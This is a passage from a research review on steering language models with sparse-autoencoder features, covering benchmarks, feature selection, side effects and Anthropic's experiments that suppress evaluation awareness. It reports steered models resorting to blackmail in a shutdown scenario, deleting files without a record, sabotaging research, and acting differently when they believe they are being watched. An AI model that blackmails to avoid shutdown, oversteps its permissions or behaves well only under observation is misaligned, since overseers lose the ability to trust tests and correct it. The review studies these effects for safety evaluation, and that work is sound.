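and the output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 leaves the bracket at 0.996. In practice, the output score is close to the probability that the amplified feature gives to a single word.

One feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has a list full of forms of "hair" and an output score of 0.808. When the researchers turned it up, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is only 0.000005. Turning this feature up moderately did not visibly change the topic. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

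Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of both Gemma models. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. Few features scored well on both. Removing features with output scores below 0.01 cut about 60% of them and raised the average number of listed words per steered text, initially between 0.5 and 0.6, by about 0.4. Removing the same number at random made no real difference. But this test favours filtering by output score, because the score and the measure of success are both based on the same list of words.

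AxBench is a more independent test because its judge is not given that list. On the larger Gemma model, features with output scores of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But in their own rerun without the filter, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter alone multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

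Part of the remaining difference may come from how they computed the score. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over five replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply first. Suppose one reply is rated 2, 0 and 2, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2. Both score zero under AxBench's rule. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises it most when a method's replies fail on different ratings.

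Each concept has one assigned feature, so when the filter removes a feature, it also removes that concept from the test. AxBench's figures for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. The comparison shows that some SAE features steer well and that a quick test can find many of them, but it doesn't show how well an SAE would do on a concept that someone else has chosen.

### Ninety autoencoders

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs to test whether features with clear meanings are also the best for steering. If so, researchers could improve steering just by making SAEs more interpretable. The study used three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

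To measure interpretability, a judge model reads 15 passages in which a feature fires and writes a description of the feature. The judge then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate it, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Four of the 14 passages come from places where the feature is known to fire, and the other ten are random. A judge that always answered "none" would usually score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only a modest improvement over that baseline.

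Wang and colleagues tested steering with AxBench's procedure on 100 features per SAE. The average scores across each model's 30 SAEs were 0.133, 0.142 and 0.171. AxBench's low scores were therefore not limited to Gemma Scope.

Wang and colleagues then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. It did so in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), where τ is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. τ was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs. Among those with about 520 active features it was −0.22, but each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs, and the negative one could easily be due to chance.

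Noise in the interpretability score can make a real link look weaker. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE five times and found little variation, with a standard deviation of 0.004 around 0.839. But among SAEs that differed in only one design setting, the random variation between training runs and checkpoints was larger than the differences between designs. The 90 SAEs differ from one another much more than those did, so noise is probably a smaller problem for them, though it may still affect the closest pairs.

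Wang and colleagues also proposed their own way to select features. They amplify a feature after a neutral opening and measure the change in the model's confidence:

|log p_after − log p_before|

Here p is the probability of whichever token is most likely in each run. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which token that is, so it finds features with a large effect of any kind.

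| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. Some of the gain is probably selection noise, because for each SAE they tried several feature sets, some very small, and kept the one that steered best.

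They claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once they select the best features. Their evidence is a second τ of −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero. However, this τ relates interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, not to how well the SAE steered afterwards. An SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 gains 100%, while one whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 gains 75% but still steers better. More interpretable SAEs could therefore keep their lead even if selection improved them by no larger a percentage than the others. The first result, a weak positive link, is better supported.

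### Labels from Stack Exchange

Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues kept using labels written by a language model, but Jørgensen and Hansen replaced them with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They took posts from 11 of the site's forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports. For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and predicted the tag whenever this share was above a threshold. A feature was labelled with a tag if these predictions matched the users' tagging well.

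Their measure of the match is a modified F1 score. With TP for correct predictions, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + wFP + FN)

The ordinary version has w = 1. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate w as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. For a tag that actually appears on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, remove features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

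On Gemma-2-9B, steering with features from several forums scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven of the forums. Results were mostly similar for the other four forums and for layer 17, so the success doesn't seem to come from overfitting. They couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a public set of SAEs.

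The comparison with LoRA uses scores from different topics. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for topics that their SAE already represents well and tested it on those, but they took the LoRA score from AxBench without rerunning LoRA on the new topics. The new topics also seem to be easier. Labels that language models write for features can be as vague as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", an example from Wang and colleagues, and it is hard to say what a reply about that should contain. Prompting also improved clearly when Jørgensen and Hansen reran it on the Stack Exchange tags, so LoRA might have improved as well.

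AxBench also took its concepts from SAE features, which already gave SAEs some help of this kind. But AxBench used existing labels whether or not they were accurate, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the closest matches, so their result shows what an SAE can do on its best topics.

Jørgensen and Hansen also attribute part of the gap to steering strength, saying that AxBench used one strength for all features while they tuned it for each feature. In fact, AxBench chose a strength for each concept. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) follows the same procedure, and *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) criticises AxBench's methods for needing it. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more thoroughly, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per feature. But when they applied their procedure to 100 random features with the usual Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with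 AxBench's. Better tuning of strength therefore can't explain most of their improvement.

### Finding the part that failed

A steering score depends on every step that produces it. Researchers train a dictionary of features, label the features, pick one for the concept and set its strength, and then a judge rates the result. A score of zero can come from any of these steps, and the examples in these papers include several kinds of failure.

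When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a feature labelled "equipment" and asked for ways to make holidays more eco-friendly, Gemma recommended wearing old shoes and buying new ones from sustainable brands. The judge gave 2 for the instruction, 1 for fluency and 0 for the concept, so the reply scored 0. The feature had changed the reply, but its label was wrong. If the label had been "shoes" and the judge had given 2 for the concept, the same reply would have scored 1.5.

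The "primary" feature of Arad and colleagues has an accurate label but little influence on what the model writes, perhaps because the later layers make little use of its direction. A better label wouldn't help, and increasing the steering strength only produced nonsense. The "China" feature and its label both seem fine, but a lower strength might have left some of Montgomery in the answer. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, neither relabelling features nor changing the strength will help.

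In one comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen separated the choice of feature from the new labels by giving the features from their pipeline their original Neuronpedia labels. Even without the output-score filter, these features steered better than random ones with the same kind of label, so the choice of feature matters apart from the new labels. Adding the filter brought only a modest further gain. They also found little difference in steering between SAEs with high and low sparsity, which weakens the suggestion from Wang and colleagues' results that AxBench had used SAEs that weren't sparse enough.

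On the concept rating alone, Jørgensen and Hansen's features scored almost as well as prompting, so most of the remaining gap was in following the instruction and writing fluently. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model. Separate ratings also help here, because a combined score can't distinguish a feature with the wrong meaning from one with the right meaning that does too much damage.

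AxBench's steering results also lack a random-direction control. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a later test of AI agents, includes one by having the judge also rate replies steered with a random direction of equal length. Without this control in AxBench, we know that SAE features did worse than prompts, but not how much better they did than a random direction.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

Prompting is the obvious comparison for controlling a model, because it is inexpensive and doesn't require access to activations. But it no longer always performs best. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors with a better objective and narrowed the gap with prompting. When the task was to keep a concept out of the replies, their method also withstood user attacks that defeated prompting. On Stanford NLP's *AxBench* leaderboard,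 HyperSteer, a network that turns a description of a concept into a steering vector, scores 1.091 against prompting's 1.075 at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model.

Jin and colleagues' method moves an activation in three small steps. A trained network computes each step from the current activation and a written description of the concept. On concepts outside the network's training data, the method scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.762. On the larger model it scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a difference small enough to be noise. Its lead on the larger model was 0.11 for concepts from the training data.

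These methods are trained on examples to get a high score. None of them is an SAE or provides a dictionary of the model's concepts. A method can therefore steer well without explaining much about the model, and may have found something real in the model even if it steers worse than others.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. A prompt can also affect every layer and have different effects on different tokens, while steering with an SAE feature adds one direction at one layer. A feature could be part of how a model handles China and still be a clumsy way to make every answer mention China.

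Prompting shows that the model can include the concept and answer the question at the same time, so an SAE's low score can't be blamed on the task being impossible. But a more informative test of whether a feature represents China is whether steering with it brings up China more than steering with random directions or other features does.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs differently. It accepts that they may be worse at acting on concepts the researcher supplies, as AxBench requires, but argues that they are useful for finding concepts nobody had thought of, such as an unexpected attribute that biases a model's decisions. An auditor can't write a prompt about a concept before knowing what it is. The auditor still has to test what the SAE finds by changing the feature and seeing whether the model's decisions change.

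## Two features for "green" that look alike and act differently

An auditor who searches a model for a concept often finds several features that seem to match it, and has to work out which ones affect the behaviour in question. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) give an example from their work at Anthropic in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. They asked a model to answer "What is the color of grass?" in one word. Two features for green fired on the same token of the prompt, in similar middle layers. Both fire most strongly on computer code that mentions green, and according to the logit lens, both directly promote green-related words. But the model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red" when the researchers inhibited one feature, and stayed the same when they inhibited the other.

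### Following the features downstream

The logit lens shows only a feature's direct effect on the next token. A feature in a middle layer can also affect the output through features in later layers, and the two "green" features feed different ones. The feature that had no effect on the answer to the grass question feeds features for hex codes, the six-digit codes that programmers use for colours. Some of these predict the next digits of a code, and others activate on lines such as "success: #6dbe5b". The feature that changed the answer feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green".

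If the first feature is about green as a hex code, inhibiting it should change the answer to a question that calls for a code. Goel and colleagues tested this by asking the model "What is the hex value of green?" Inhibiting the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF. The three pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue, so the answer changed from pure green to pure blue. The model still wrote a valid code, which suggests that the intervention changed the colour and didn't just damage the model. A complete comparison would also inhibit the colour-naming feature on the hex question, but Goel and colleagues don't report that result.

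Another example uses the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" and three features that all seem related to blue. Judging by the later features each one feeds into, the first appears to be about colour in general, the second about red, green and blue as a set, and the third about naming the colour blue. Only inhibiting the third feature changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

### Ranking the connections

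These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Instead of rebuilding the activation at one layer, it predicts the output of one component, the multilayer perceptron, in every layer of the model. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so it has one encoder direction and several decoder directions. The direct connection from a feature s to a later feature t is

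V = eₜ · Σ dₛ

where the sum covers the decoder directions of s for the layers between the two. V is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t.

Many of these weights are accidents. The model represents millions of features in activations with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated features overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a one-layer model. To complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to follow the token "IN" with "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

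Goel and colleagues reduce the problem by adjusting each weight for how much the two features fire together:

W = V × E[fₛ fₜ] / E[fₜ]

E is an average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average strength of s, weighted by how strongly t fires on each token. Suppose V is 3 for one target, but s averages only 0.01 where that target fires, so W is 0.03. A second target has a V of only 0.5, but s averages 2 where it fires, so W is 1 and this target ranks much higher.

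The adjustment can also hide real connections. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so W is zero however important the suppression is. W also leaves out any influence that passes through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

### Ten groups of look-alikes

To test whether downstream connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but inhibiting only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the candidates by how likely each was to be that feature. If the right feature comes in place r among n candidates, its normalised rank is

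(r − 1) / (n − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its top downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard information, Opus did only slightly better than chance, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked features that look alike in that information. Even with all three kinds of information, its score corresponds to a rank of about 2.4 out of five, where chance would give 3.

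Ten groups are too few to establish much. Adding downstream features to the standard information improved the average by 0.091. If the right feature had moved from last place to first in just one group, with the other nine unchanged, the average would have improved by 0.1. Opus ranked each group six to ten times with the candidates in different orders, which evens out the effect of order but doesn't add new cases.

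If Opus had guessed at random but kept the same guess within each group, the average would have had a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best score is only slightly more than one standard deviation below 0.5. Comparisons between rows should be less noisy because they use the same groups, but Goel and colleagues give no error margins. They present the work as preliminary.

The test also lacks a comparison with Arad and colleagues' output score, which measures how strongly an amplified feature promotes a word. With only five candidates and one prompt, a researcher can inhibit each feature and check the answer. Ranking by connections would be more useful for choosing which of thousands of features to test.

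### Desperation in a shutdown scenario

Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety question. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers tested whether amplifying a feature related to desperation would change that.

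Shortly before this study, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it read the stories. Anthropic argues that these representations affect the model's behaviour whether or not they correspond to feelings.

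In Haiku, several desperation features fired on similar texts and promoted similar words. One fed into features about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others fed into features about discussing it. Adding the first feature's direction to the activations made Haiku resort to blackmail, but adding any of the others had no effect.

The look-alikes are a useful control because they show that steering with a feature related to desperation isn't enough to cause blackmail. But Goel and colleagues don't report how often the steered model chose blackmail, or what effect random directions of equal length had. The feature may have made the model act out of something like desperation, or it may have made the model less likely to recognise the test. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure what else changes when the feature is active.

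### Separate by correlation, entangled when steered

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured such side effects for concepts whose correct labels they knew. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for 382,459 of these sentences, and kept another 1,007 for testing. They could also vary how often two labels, such as "science" and "positive", appeared together in the training data.

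The features looked well separated when judged by correlation, since most helped to predict only one of the four concepts. But no single feature captured a whole concept, and a probe generally improved little after the first ten or so features.

If features are this specialised, steering one should change only its own concept. To check, Mueller and colleagues picked the best feature for each label and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes on the last layer then measured how the model's representation of every label had changed. From these measurements, they calculated each feature's selectivity:

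selectivity = |change in the feature's own label| / Σ |changes in labels of other concepts|

A second score, independence, has the same numerator. Its denominator adds up the changes that the other concepts' features cause in this label. These are the average scores when the correlation between two of the labels was only 0.1, with the best score in brackets:

| Model and score | ReLU SAE (the basic design) | Top-K SAE (keeps a fixed number of features active) | Shift SAE (trained on differences between pairs of activations) |
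|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, independence | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.28 (0.76) |
| Pythia, selectivity | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.33 (0.85) |
| Gemma, independence | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| Gemma, selectivity | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.30 (0.75) |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one, though each can still be fairly small. If a feature changes its own label by 3 and seven others by 1 each, its selectivity is 3/7, or 0.43. Judging by the best scores, a few features came much closer to controlling one concept. Raising the correlation between the two labels to 0.9 made little difference in most cases.

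Mueller and colleagues chose the features in this table by using gradients to estimate each feature's effect on each label. This matters because Arad and colleagues found that the features that best detect a concept often aren't the ones that produce it. Choosing features by correlation instead gave a similar pattern, with slightly better scores. The probes are also unlikely to have caused the pattern, since each one predicted its own concept accurately and the others no better than chance.

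Mueller and colleagues also amplified two features at once. The combined effect on a label was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. This doesn't show that the features control separate concepts. Suppose one feature raises "science" by 3 and "positive" by 1, and another raises "science" by 0.5 and "positive" by 2. If together they raise "science" by 3.5 and "positive" by 3, their effects add up exactly even though each feature changes both concepts.

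The study covers only four concepts, in artificial sentences and two fairly small models. Its scores measure probe readings, not the text the models write. The study also doesn't subtract the effect of a random vector of equal length, so some of the side effects may come from the length of the added vector rather than its direction.

### Predicting the side effects

Side effects may come from the feature itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that when SAE features have structured effects on the output, those effects usually spread over several directions. Overlap between features may also contribute. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds 3 units along the other.

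Overlap may even make steering easier. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours generally needed less amplification. The rank correlation was −0.546 across 73 features in Gemma-2-9B, and weaker in the other models and layers. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering such a feature also activates neighbours that promote refusal. Choosing features because they are easy to steer may therefore lead to more side effects, but Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects.

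In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations and counted how many features in a later layer changed, relative to the size of the effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 small, features with closer neighbours tended to change more of the later features by this measure, with a rank correlation of 0.466.

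Duan then trained a predictor on some of the features and used it to rank others before steering them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features ranked best changed 0.209 later features per unit of effect, while those ranked worst changed 0.281. The gap was much smaller in Gemma-2-2B (0.433 against 0.450). The most informative property of a feature also differed between models, so researchers would probably have to steer a sample of features in each new model before they could predict the side effects of the rest.

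## Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against awareness of being tested

Side effects matter more when a steering experiment informs a judgement about a released model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 artificial scenarios where it could do something harmful, such as delete evidence. The model never took the harmful action, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well because it recognised the test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

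Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, describes an attempt to suppress this awareness by steering. Discarding replies that mention a test would not have been enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Finding the directions

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of the model, then compared how strongly its features activated in an early version and the final one. On several sets of misbehaviour tests, features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had grown most. One of these features fires on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious".

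The researchers picked four features from this comparison and found six more by other means, such as checking which features were active when the model said it was being tested. They also made four ordinary steering vectors, each from a single pair of prompts. One was the final-token activation for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the final-token activation for "The following is a real scenario".

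They then steered against each of the 14 directions at every token. They scaled the SAE directions to the same length, a fixed multiple of the average activation's length at that layer, but the system card doesn't give the multiple. They multiplied the four prompt-pair vectors by the same number, so these vectors differed in length. The researchers chose strengths by trial and error, looking for large effects without garbled text, and excluded replies that a classifier marked as garbled.

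The control was to suppress ten random SAE features at the same length as the chosen ones. This may be stricter than using random directions of the same length.

### Rates with and without steering

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often in the 100 scenarios. Some directions also made it misbehave. The table includes two other sets of scenarios, and rates for the older Claude Sonnet 4 where Anthropic reports them:

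| Scenarios | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

In the first set, most directions either had no effect or produced misbehaviour rates between 1% and 5%. The random features reduced mentions of testing less than the chosen directions did, and none led to misbehaviour.

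The highest of the 14 rates, 8 cases in 100, is partly selection noise, and a sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. But the ten controls on the same 100 scenarios produced no harmful actions in about 1,000 runs. If steering of any kind caused misbehaviour even 1% of the time, we would expect about ten cases. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

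In one scenario, company emails show that an AI assistant has been sharing trade secrets with students, and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. After the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This is some evidence that recognising a test can affect a reply even when the reply doesn't mention the test.

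The researchers also steered the model in longer conversations, in which another AI played the user and looked for misbehaviour. Steering along several directions again increased misbehaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### What the rates imply

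Researchers need three observations to conclude that the model's good behaviour in a test depended partly on recognising the test. The model must behave well in the test, behave worse when researchers suppress its recognition of the test, and not behave worse after comparable disturbances.

Anthropic draws this conclusion but attributes only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors to evaluation awareness. Its researchers found no evidence of strategic deception and suggest that recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more salient to the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further, saying that the model was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass and that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. The steering results don't show a deliberate choice, and the research-sabotage scores suggest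 that the model had also improved in other ways. Even when steered, it misbehaved in only a few percent of the sabotage scenarios, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.

However, that compares a steered model with an unsteered one. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better because it recognised some tests, so steering might have raised its rate of misbehaviour too. The 8–9% figure is also not an estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the steering may have suppressed recognition only partly and the 100 scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training.

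Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models can also comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing evaluation awareness didn't increase self-preservation in either of the two models steered.

### Repeats on the 2026 models

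Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and described the increases in misbehaviour as "modest" (quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*). In April, Anthropic reported results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This time the researchers used three vectors, each built from many pairs of prompts, and steered in every layer. They used a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the length of an average activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which strange output remained negligible.

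All three vectors reduced mentions of testing and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help users do harm. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. As controls, the researchers used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

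In June, Anthropic steered Claude Mythos 5 at a strength of only 0.01 in 200 scenarios, many of them likely to prompt mentions of testing. Only one of three vectors clearly reduced these mentions and increased misbehaviour. It came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched. The five controls had no consistent effect on mentions of testing, but their effects on misbehaviour were comparable to or smaller than this vector's. The increase in misbehaviour is therefore much weaker evidence than the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the random features caused no such increase.

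In the conversations that changed most, Claude Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may contribute more to acting on such concerns than to noticing them.

Two later reports measure evaluation awareness instead of steering against it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 uses probes and follow-up questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no steering experiment of this kind. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. In some conversations, the descriptions indicated that the model believed the scenario was fake, and it still took an unauthorised action. If the descriptions are accurate, recognising a test is not always enough to produce good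 behaviour.

### Damage, other concepts and excessive strength

Another possible explanation is that steering damaged the model. The ten random features are good evidence against this, but their lengths were matched only to the other SAE directions, not to the four prompt-pair vectors, and they may not disrupt the model's reasoning by the same amount. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't reason aloud about the deletion. Anthropic says this is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios and acknowledges that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. A better check would compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate under random directions that lower scores on unrelated reasoning tasks by the same amount.

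The directions may also represent other concepts. If one of them combined evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, subtracting that direction would make the model less ethical whether or not the model recognised a test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team also doubts that this happened here, but lists it as an important possibility to check.

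There is some evidence that steering changes more than the model's awareness of being tested. Aranguri and Bloom found that the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" may also make a model friendlier. Anthropic cites this finding and partly confirmed it in internal experiments. In the file-deletion example, the reply steered with this direction begins with "I'd be happy to help". Similarly, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content, which promotes the word "fraud", might make the model less alert to fraud within the scenario as well as less likely to treat the scenario as a test.

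Evaluation awareness may be more than one concept. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes remarks by Qwen3-32B that a user is testing its abilities from remarks that a user is testing its boundaries. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark. In the tests of Claude Mythos 5, three measures of awareness were only weakly correlated.

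Researchers can check whether the steering affects concepts other than test awareness by applying it in scenarios where the model shows no sign of recognising a test. If misbehaviour rises there too, suppressed awareness can't be the reason. The financial-crimes scenarios come closest to this check, since the model mentioned testing in only 10% of them. Steering caused no misbehaviour in these scenarios, but the model may have recognised more of the tests than it mentioned, and the scenarios may have offered little temptation to misbehave.

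The third rival explanation is that the steering was too strong. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token can push a feature below zero, which never happens naturally in an SAE. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the researcher subtracts 5, the activation ends up where a strength of −3 would put it. Ablation avoids this because it sets the feature's strength to zero. If ablating the same features also increased misbehaviour, this explanation would be less likely.

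Steering in every layer can also be stronger than the strength at each layer would imply, because the additions accumulate. In a hypothetical model with 50 layers, adding a vector 0.1 times the length of an average activation at each layer, always in the same direction, would add up to five times that length. With 0.01, the total would be half that length. The true total depends on how much the directions differ between layers and how later layers respond.

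A model might also react to being steered. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a steering vector. The best one detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training. These models were trained for this task, so the result doesn't show that Claude noticed the steering. Random steering vectors provide a partial check, since the model could notice those too.

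### Dormant pathways

Even a specific effect of moderate strength can come from a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this for activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), they describe a toy network with three hidden numbers. The first, h₁, equals the input but isn't connected to the output. The second, h₂, is connected to the output but is always zero. The third, h₃, also equals the input and does all the work:

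output = 2h₂ + h₃

An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from 5, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

h ← h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output because the difference in h₁ changes h₂, which activates a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run. Replacing h₃ with 5 would have the same effect, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that v carries the input to the output.

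Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to remove the part of v that can't affect the output and patch again. Here that leaves h₂, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. The second is to measure how much each part varies across ordinary inputs. Here h₁ varies but h₂ never does.

Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model that had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while the corresponding figure for patching the whole component was −8%. A larger effect from the part than from the whole suggests, but does not prove, that the direction is not genuine, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also had a larger effect than patching its whole site. Other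 researchers have replied that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 subtracted directions instead of patching them, but it could also have affected a dormant pathway. The researchers checked whether four of the SAE features were related to behaviour in unsteered runs. They had an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often, reply ten times to each of the 100 artificial scenarios. Among the replies that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour a little better than chance. These features are therefore not dormant, although they account for only a small part of the variation in behaviour. The check didn't cover the four prompt-pair vectors.

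### Compensation and unnatural activations

Later layers can compensate for an ablation and make its target look unimportant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found this in GPT-2 small on the same kind of name task. When researchers ablated the attention heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads did much of the copying instead. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair as an obstacle to fully reverse-engineering a network, because it prevents interventions from giving clean information.

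Suppose head A adds 4 to the correct name's score, and head B adds nothing while A works but adds 3 when A is missing. Ablating A then lowers the score by only 1. A researcher can expose this compensation by holding B at its original value of zero while ablating A, which lowers the score by the full 4. Compensation could also have hidden some of the effect of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's experiment, including in the financial-crimes scenarios. Measuring awareness in later layers after steering would show whether the model had restored it.

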